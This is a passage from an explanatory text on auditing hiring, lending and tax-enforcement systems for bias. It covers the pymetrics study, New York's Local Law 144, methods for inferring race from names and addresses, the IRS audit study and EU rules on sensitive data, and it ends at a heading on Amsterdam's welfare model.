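There are still good arguments for using controls. Ferrara points out in his thesis that an audit without them may find a model unfair for relying on a legitimate feature, such as education, and so lead to a correction that makes the model less useful. Leaving out controls can also hide bias. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, equal selection rates mean that the tool favours men. For rankings whose formula the auditor can't see, Ferrara describes a test called CONDOR. It removes from both the ranking and the protected attribute everything that the permitted features can predict, then checks whether the two remainders are related. It can detect complicated relationships that a simple regression would miss, but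 its result still depends on which features the auditor permits.

Much of the disagreement is about responsibility. An employer may accept that women have had less access to a certificate but argue that the employer did not cause this disparity and needs certified staff. A critic can answer that the tool passes on the earlier disadvantage and that the employer should show that the job requires the certificate. The employer's argument is much weaker for grades, performance ratings and other controls that the employer itself assigned, because adjusting for them assumes that its past decisions were fair. A careful auditor reports the gap before and after adjustment, adds the controls one at a time so that readers can see which one closes it, and explains who set each control and why the job requires it.

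## What records from hiring tools show

Few vendors of hiring tools let outsiders see their decision records. Most of the public evidence comes from one vendor that gave its data to independent researchers and from the audits that New York City requires employers to publish. In both cases, the result depends heavily on which records the auditor combines before computing an impact ratio.

### The pymetrics study

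The vendor, pymetrics, screens job applicants with online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not edit or block their findings.

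Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 players who already do the job for that employer from random player profiles in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, which in effect measures how much the applicant plays like the current staff. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a lower score becomes "do not recommend".

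The models recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants per position. The data do not include employers' final choices. But each position drew about 2,400 applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues think employers were very likely to reject anyone the models did not recommend.

About 40% of applicants reported their race. The table shows the results for the four largest groups, first with all positions pooled and then for each position. The last column gives the results after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing many positions at once.

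| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) |

All the pooled ratios are above 0.8, so the tool as a whole passes the four-fifths rule, but many individual positions do not. The researchers tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, and they used the stricter definition of adverse impact, which also requires statistical significance. Even after the correction, about one position in ten showed adverse impact against black applicants and one in nineteen against Asian applicants. Sex made much less difference.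 Seventeen positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men.

The affected positions drew 25.87% of all applications from black applicants, and 30.70% of black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the figures were 14.74% and 18.53%. If the models had recommended every group at the rate of the most-selected group in each affected position, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. Dividing 11,513 by the 39,986 applications that black applicants sent to these positions gives an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 6 points in the pooled data.

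A gap of a given size is easier to detect in a larger sample, which partly explains why the test flagged these popular positions. They averaged about 490 applications each from black applicants, while the other positions tested averaged fewer than 170. Some positions with fewer applicants may well have gaps that the test missed.

The gaps may also look too large because the comparison group in each position is whichever group had the highest selection rate there, and a group may come out highest partly by luck. The correction for multiple tests doesn't allow for this. But this luck should affect Hispanic applicants about as much as black applicants, since Hispanic applicants sent nearly as many applications (about 133,000 compared with 155,000) to a similar number of positions. Only six positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants, so luck cannot explain most of the 82 that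 showed it against black applicants.

### How pooling hides gaps

Suppose that a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, and that 200 white and 200 black people apply for each.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.50, against black applicants |
| Warehouse worker | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.50, against white applicants |
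| Both jobs pooled | 180 of 400 (45%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 1.00 |

Each job has a large gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 6), but the gaps cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Black applicants for analyst jobs don't benefit when the vendor's tool favors black applicants for warehouse jobs.

The pooled pymetrics figures probably look good mainly because the many positions with small gaps diluted the large gaps in the others. Gaps in opposite directions are less likely to be the main reason, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the problem. The average impact ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

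Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a racial gap in selection rates that exists in no single job. Suppose an employer accepts 60% of applicants for one job and 30% for another, regardless of race. If 900 of 1,000 white applicants choose the first job and 900 of 1,000 black applicants choose the second, the pooled selection rates are 57% for white applicants and 33% for black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.58.

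Bommasani and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should test each position separately. US federal guidelines on hiring already apply the four-fifths rule job by job, because they were written for a single employer, not a vendor that serves 156. A position-level audit needs enough applicants in each position, and more than half of the 1,746 positions had too few applicants recorded as black to test. For those positions, an auditor could combine several rounds of hiring for the same job at the same employer instead of pooling different jobs.

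### Earlier audits of the same vendor

Two earlier studies had reached favourable conclusions about pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2021 study, funded by the company, in which outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. In 2023 the company's own researchers pooled applications across all positions and employers, compared selection rates, and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

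Both results are consistent with the position-level findings. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data, they found much the same as the company. The 2021 study examined how pymetrics built its models, not how those models treated the people who later applied. A constraint that works on the training data can fail if the real applicants differ from the people in that data. Seven models is also a very small sample, because if one position in ten has adverse impact, seven positions chosen at random will all be free of it almost half the time.

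### Rejection by every employer

When someone applies for several jobs, the same vendor may assess them each time. Applicants can take the pymetrics tests only once every 330 days, so all their applications in that period rely on the same results. In some cases the same model also evaluates those applications, since 42 models were used for positions at more than one company.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 3% would have been rejected everywhere. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more exact baseline from the rejection rates of the positions people applied to, and the share of people rejected everywhere was above that baseline for every number of applications.

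They attribute the excess to the shared vendor, citing data from an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere matched the baseline. However, the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so the employers had no strong or weak candidates to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judged them independently would still often reject the same people. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the excess comes from the vendor.

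The researchers could also rerun the decisions, which is impossible with human recruiters. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 random applicants on 495 models and got usable results for 939 applicants. Each of them got recommendations from at least 52 models, so none was rejected by all the models. But people apply to only some positions, and in a simulation where applicants chose among positions linked to their real choices, they had to apply to 25 before the chance of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

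### New York City's Local Law 144

Bommasani and colleagues needed a special agreement to see any records. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was meant to make some of this information public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and that they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must carry out the audit, and the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

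For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law requires no significance test and sets no minimum ratio, so no result counts as a failure. It also doesn't cover age or disability.

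Calculating the impact ratio at the median score can hide a gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and this group includes 14% of the men and 6% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. As DLA Piper explains, the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives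 it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that describes the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit.

Of the 44 reports, 75% used records of real decisions. Such records may come from many employers and many kinds of job, and the city's own example of the calculation appears to merge them all. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes little or none of its own data, and readers usually couldn't tell how much was included. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different companies, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. The companies may have used the same pooled data, but the reports don't make this clear. For 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job.

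Another 16% of the reports used test data, which the law permits when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another report used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Random scores have no relation to race or sex, so auditing them does not test the tool. The remaining 9% did not make clear what kind of data they used.

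In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An audit may report dozens of ratios, many of them for small groups whose rates vary a lot by chance, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. An earlier study of 13 reports found that 96% of their 386 ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also treated the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both as separate results. Of these results, 23% included a ratio below 0.8, and none of those were breakdowns by sex alone. In 41% of the results with a ratio below 0.8, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The others showed no clear pattern. Without significance tests, it is hard to know how many of these gaps are due to chance.

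### Missing group data

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to count these people but leaves them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, the true selection rate of any one group must lie between two limits:

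selected / (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here "selected" and "applied" count only the group's known members. Both limits assume that all x people belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

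Suppose an audit lists 1,000 white applicants, of whom the tool selected 500, and 400 black applicants, of whom it selected 180. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the published impact ratio is 0.90. Another 300 applicants did not state their race. If all 300 were black, the black selection rate would be 180/700, or 26%, if the tool selected none of them, and 480/700, or 69%, if it selected all of them. The true impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.37, if the white selection rate stays at 50%.

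Across the published audits, 70% of impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption. It counts all the missing people as members of each group in turn, but they can't all belong to every group and are unlikely to all belong to even one. If the missing people instead have the same mix of groups as the others, the figure falls to 28%. In the example, about 86 of the 300 would then be black, and the range for the impact ratio would narrow to between 0.74 and 1.09. The lower end still assumes that the tool rejected all 86.

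The milder assumption may be too mild, though. Gerchick and colleagues concluded from earlier research that people who withhold their race probably don't resemble those who state it. They kept the extreme assumption partly for this reason and partly because it was easier to explain. The 70% figure is best read as the share of ratios that missing data could overturn, not as an estimate of how many tools fail.

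An auditor can narrow the range without guessing anyone's race, because the log shows whether the tool selected or rejected each applicant whose race is missing. If it selected 140 of the 300 and rejected 160, the count of rejected black applicants can be short by at most 160. The lower limit for the black selection rate rises to 180/560, or 32%, and the lowest possible impact ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.64. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to publish selection rates for people with missing data, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this.

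When most of the data are missing, an auditor can learn almost nothing from the limits. About two million pymetrics applicants did not report their race. The formula, applied to the pooled figures, gives a lowest possible impact ratio of about 0.05 for black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the amount of adverse impact, because many positions had too few people with a known race to test. That is plausible for the number of affected positions and people, but the missing applicants could make the gap for any one position larger or smaller.

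### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

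The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The department had not used its own formal review procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt report that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller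 identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DCI also produced the reports with identical results that Gerchick and colleagues found.

The refusals probably matter more than the promises, because better handling of complaints won't bring many missing audits to light. Rejected applicants can hardly complain about a missing audit if they don't know a tool was used, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to send them the required notice.

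Enforcement may nevertheless become stricter. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that the enforcing agency had more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities included algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions. WilmerHale advised companies to list the automated employment tools they use.

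### US federal policy on disparate impact

New York has promised more enforcement, while the federal government has moved toward less. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination. Under its disparate impact doctrine, a practice with unequal effects can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. Workers must first show that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, but the workers can still win if they show a less discriminatory alternative exists. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 to help apply this law.

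A 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, put the disparate impact doctrine under scrutiny. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office argued that the guidelines hold employers liable for unequal effects alone and so push them to make decisions based on race. In its view, the law forbids only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and would require workers to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and to identify an alternative that serves the employer's purpose equally well.

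The EEOC then asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its guidelines, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

These changes do not repeal the statute. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, and workers can still sue their employers. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate-impact provisions still protect workers from unfair barriers created by AI. But for now, employers have little reason to expect a federal agency to act on an impact ratio alone. New York's audit requirement is a city law and does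 not depend on the federal guidelines.

If the courts adopt the Justice Department's view, statistics like those from pymetrics will carry less weight. Workers would need much stronger evidence about why a gap arose and whether another tool would do the job equally well, and decision records contain little evidence on either question.

### Questions the records leave open

The pymetrics games include no questions about race, yet the models built on them produced racial gaps. One possible cause is the training method, in which a model learns to separate an employer's current staff from random profiles. If the staff are mostly white and the random profiles are more mixed, any difference in how racial groups play helps the model separate the two sets, even if it is irrelevant to the job. The model may then favour applicants who play like white employees. But the games might also measure something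 that matters for the job and differs between the groups of applicants. Both explanations could produce the same log of decisions, so an auditor would need the training data to choose between them.

The log doesn't show whether the score is valid either, that is, whether people with high scores do the job better. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability or later performance, so they could establish adverse impact, but not whether the employers had a business justification for it or whether pymetrics could have built a fairer model that worked as well. Even if an employer has performance reviews, they cover only the people it hired.

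Selection rates also leave out everyone who never applied. If an employer advertises mainly where white job-seekers will see it, 1,000 white people and 40 black people might apply. A tool that selects half of each group has a perfect impact ratio, although the employer reached very few black candidates. The results also leave out people who began an application and gave up. Bommasani and colleagues removed applications without a score, so someone who couldn't finish the games because of a disability, for example, is not counted as a rejection.

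## Finding out which group people belong to

An auditor must sort people into groups before comparing them, but many audited parties have never recorded who belongs to which group, sometimes because of the law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans racial discrimination in lending, and the rules under it generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages, where another law requires them to ask. According to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026), the restriction was meant to keep the information from lenders who would use it to discriminate. It also makes it hard to check whether lenders discriminate. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that US health plans could ask new members about race but could not get the same information from existing ones. Data on religion,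 disability and sexual orientation are even scarcer, partly because many people have good reasons not to disclose them.

### Asking, linking and judging by eye

The obvious way to find out which group people belong to is to ask them, on a form that the decision-maker never sees. Their own answers are usually the best labels available, but few people may give one. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in a voluntary survey. People who answer may also differ from people who don't. LinkedIn's researchers tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of the bias right, but they could not reliably get its size right.

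An auditor can also link the records to an official register that includes race. This works in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. But *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) points out that the vast majority of US states, including California, don't ask voters their race. Linking also leaves out anyone who isn't on the register or whose name and address don't match.

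If there are photographs or videos, annotators can judge each person's group by eye. Their labels record how someone looks to a stranger, which is useful if the suspected discrimination depends on appearance. Appearance is a poor guide to religion and to most disabilities, and annotators may disagree about people of mixed ancestry. Some image collections avoid these problems by asking the people pictured which groups they belong to.

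### Inference from name and address

When none of these is possible, US auditors often infer race from a person's surname and address. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses two census tables. One shows how people with each surname divide among racial groups, and the other shows what share of each group lives in each area. The method combines them with Bayes' rule:

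P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 60% to group B. A person with that surname lives in an area where 0.2% of all members of group A and 0.05% of all members of group B live. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.2% = 0.08% for A and 0.60 × 0.05% = 0.03% for B, so the probability that the person belongs to group A is 0.08/0.11, or about 73%. Based on the surname alone, B is more likely, but members of A are four times as likely to live in the area. The second factor must be the share of the group that lives in the area. Using the group's share of the area's population instead would count the overall size of the group twice.

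A newer version adds a third factor for the first name. If the person's first name is twice as common in group A as in group B, the probability rises to 0.16/0.19, or 84%.

Both versions assume that within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) calls this assumption implausible in many cases, since relatives who share a surname often live near each other. The method also requires census tables by race, which many European countries don't have.

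### From probabilities to a gap

An auditor can use the probabilities to estimate the gap in two ways, which can give very different estimates even if every probability is right. One is to assign each person to their most likely group and treat these labels as real. The other is to weight people by their probabilities, so that someone with a 73% chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.73 of a person in A and 0.27 of a person in B.

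Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a lender and two neighbourhoods. The richer neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives. The first two rows of the table are their examples, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to different lending policies. Gaps are in percentage points in favour of group A.

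| Approval rates | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area: everyone. Poorer area: no one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Richer area: A 70%, B 80%. Poorer area: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Richer area: A 80%, B 70%. Poorer area: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| Both areas: A 80%, B 70% | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Assigning each person to their most likely group labels everyone in the richer area as A and everyone in the poorer area as B, so the estimated gap between the groups is the gap between the two areas. This estimate is too large in the first three rows, where the richer area does much better, and too small in the last row, where the areas hardly differ.

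Weighting gives the right answer if the lender treats neighbours from different groups alike, as in the first row. If the lender favours A over B within each neighbourhood, weighting understates the gap, because it credits part of A's advantage to B. The error in a group's estimated rate is

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance between group membership and approval within areas) / (the group's share of all applicants).

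In the third row, the covariance for group A within each area is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021. Dividing by A's share of applicants, 0.5, gives 0.042. The method therefore estimates A's approval rate 4.2 points too low and B's 4.2 points too high, so the estimated gap is 21.6 points instead of 30. This is a problem for auditors because the error from weighting is largest when similar people from different groups are treated differently.

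Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications, for which the applicants' race is known, and inferred race from location alone. Assigning people to their most likely group overstated the gaps between white applicants and both black and Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Labeling only people whose most likely group had a probability above 90% made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants without a label. Weighting also seems to have understated a gap in small-business lending. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites an analysis of online loan applications in which weighting gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when the researchers estimated race from images.

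Errors in labelling people's race can still bias a regression. Suppose an insurer charges black drivers $100 more than white drivers. If 80% of the drivers labelled black are black, and so are 5% of those labelled white, the gap between the labelled groups will be only $75, provided the mislabelled drivers are typical of their true groups. Xin and colleagues show that the gap shrinks in this way even when most labels are right. In their North Carolina car-insurance data, however, the labelling errors varied with an area's racial mix and wealth and were related to prices, so a regression could also exaggerate the gap.

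These errors matter because regulators have acted on such estimates. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used the method in a $98 million case against the car lender Ally Bank. Critics questioned whether guesses about borrowers' race could support a penalty of that size, and later studies of mortgage data found that the method tended to overstate disparities.

Some newer methods replace one assumption with another. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents a method which assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. The paper uses this method to study who claims the US tax deduction for mortgage interest. The assumption could fail if, for example, surnames are related to income in ways the records don't capture.

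### The study of US tax audits

An auditor who can't remove the bias may still be able to find its direction. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, which examined whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, checked black people's tax returns more often than other people's. The IRS collects no data on race.

The researchers had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627, or 0.53%, for a tax audit. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being black from first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. At least one of these was missing for 27% of returns, and in those cases they used the remaining information.

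They then estimated the gap in two ways. Weighting by probability gave a tax audit rate of 1.24% for black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. For the second estimate, they fitted a straight line to the relationship between the probability of being black and the tax audit rate, and read off its values at 0% and 100%. This gave a gap of 1.34 points. With Y for whether the IRS audited a taxpayer, B for whether the taxpayer is black and b for the estimated probability, the two estimates in a large sample are

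weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

gap from the line = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The covariance in the first formula is positive if the IRS audits black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being black. The covariance in the second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, it more often audits those with a higher estimated probability. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. This range isn't always useful; in the third row of the lending table, it would run from 22 points to an impossible 135.

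To check the signs of the two covariances, Treasury economists matched taxpayers to North Carolina voter records and found a unique match for 47% of them, about 2.5 million people. Both covariances were clearly positive, and matches in six other states gave similar results. From this, Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The conclusion depends on the matched voters being representative of the rest of the country. Without any assumption about the covariances, no one could even tell from the data which group the IRS audited more.

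Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to working people on low and middle incomes. Among claimants, the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Among everyone else, the gap was 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points. The upper figure is less certain because the true gap for this group in North Carolina was slightly above the estimate from the line.

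The IRS does not know taxpayers' race and automatically selects most of the claimants it audits, so different treatment of identical returns is an unlikely cause. To look for another cause, the researchers used returns that the IRS had picked at random for detailed research audits, which show how much people underpaid whether or not their returns looked suspicious. The researchers ranked the claimants in this sample in several ways and simulated auditing the same share of claimants as the IRS did.

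| Returns selected for a tax audit | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

A model that predicts overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the actual gap, while one that predicts all unpaid tax reverses it. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, which inflates credits. The largest underpayments came mainly from people who hid business income, few of whom were black. According to public documents, the main IRS program for selecting claimants to audit looks for ineligible credit claims. Together, these findings are strong evidence that this objective causes much of the gap, although the IRS's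 own model is confidential.

An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. If the IRS changed its objective and audited as many claimants as before, the total cost would rise almost tenfold, but it would also detect much more unpaid tax.

Elzayn and colleagues first circulated the study in 2023 and published it in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. A separate working paper confirmed the disparity in a national sample of people living in certain tax-subsidised apartments. Congressional leaders called for a closer look at race in tax enforcement, according to Kamath, Ng and Shanthikumar (2024), who study whether similar biases affect corporate tax enforcement.

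### European law on sensitive data

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these categories, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so auditors can test for a gap between men and women much more easily than for one between ethnic groups. Inferring ethnicity from names probably doesn't avoid the rule, because the inferred labels would also be data about ethnic origin.

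At the same time, the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to look for and correct bias in high-risk systems such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. Article 10(5) of the original 2024 Act was meant to resolve the conflict by letting providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect bias. Deployers, the companies that use a system, had no such permission, and neither did providers of other systems.

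In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider exception. The EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that negotiators restored the "strict necessity" standard. The result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It deletes Article 10(5) and inserts a new Article 4a, which permits the processing of special categories of data "to the extent strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction" in high-risk systems. It sets six conditions:

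- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures protect privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
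- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

Article 4a also lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, process such data under the same conditions, but it expressly does not oblige them to look for bias. The duty on providers of high-risk systems was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The permission already applies so that providers can prepare.

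Read literally, the ban on access by other parties stops a company that relies on Article 4a from giving an independent auditor its records on ethnicity, which is a serious obstacle to outside audits. The auditor could still write the tests and let the company run them, as in Amsterdam, or seek the explicit consent of the people concerned, which is a separate exception in the GDPR. Even with Article 4a, a company that has never asked people about their ethnicity must persuade them to answer. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

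### The privacy objection

These limits reflect the concern that a list of people's race or religion is dangerous whatever its original purpose. Osoba and colleagues mention the risks that someone will identify individuals from supposedly aggregate results, or that an organisation will later use the data to discriminate. When the data is inferred, a person may also be given a wrong label that stays with them. But if nobody collects or estimates the data, discrimination is much harder to detect, which harms the people the secrecy is meant to protect.

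One option is to give the data to a trusted third party. Airbnb uses an outside organisation to estimate guests' race when it measures gaps in how often hosts accept bookings, and Meta relies on outside facilitators to measure fairness in advertising. But the third party then becomes a target for theft and legal demands, and in Europe, giving it sensitive data could breach Article 4a.

Another is to release only totals. LinkedIn combines this with encryption, so that no single team sees both a member's estimated race and how the system treated that member:

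1. The fairness team estimates the probabilities from names, locations and survey answers. The product team holds the model's scores and outcomes.
2. Each team encrypts its list of member IDs with its own key, and the other team encrypts the list again. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so the teams can match members without exchanging readable IDs.
3. The product team encrypts the outcomes. The fairness team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the member's probability and adds up the products, without being able to read the outcomes.
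4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the data on individuals.

The encryption allows only addition and multiplication by known numbers. This suits weighting, because a weighted average needs little else, but it also means that LinkedIn's results can have the bias that weighting introduces.

For extra protection, a program randomly changes some survey answers before the calculation. With six racial categories, it keeps the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 5), where a smaller ε gives more privacy. If e^ε is 5, it keeps about half the answers and changes the rest to one of the other five categories, so nobody who sees a record can be sure it is true.

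Totals can still reveal an individual's data. If someone has a total for 101 members and another for 100 of the same members, they can subtract one from the other to get the remaining member's value. LinkedIn therefore sets minimum group sizes and prohibits certain measurements. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so the encryption protects members from curious employees but doesn't let an outsider verify the results.

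## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare model on live cases

From 2019 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city had applicants' sex, age and nationality on record, so it did not have to guess which groups they belonged to. It tested the model for bias, corrected it and tried it on real applicants in 2023, when the bias came back in the opposite direction. Independent evaluations of public-sector systems in actual use are rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency. Smart Check is especially useful to study because outsiders could follow it from the training data to the live trial.

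### The model and its labels

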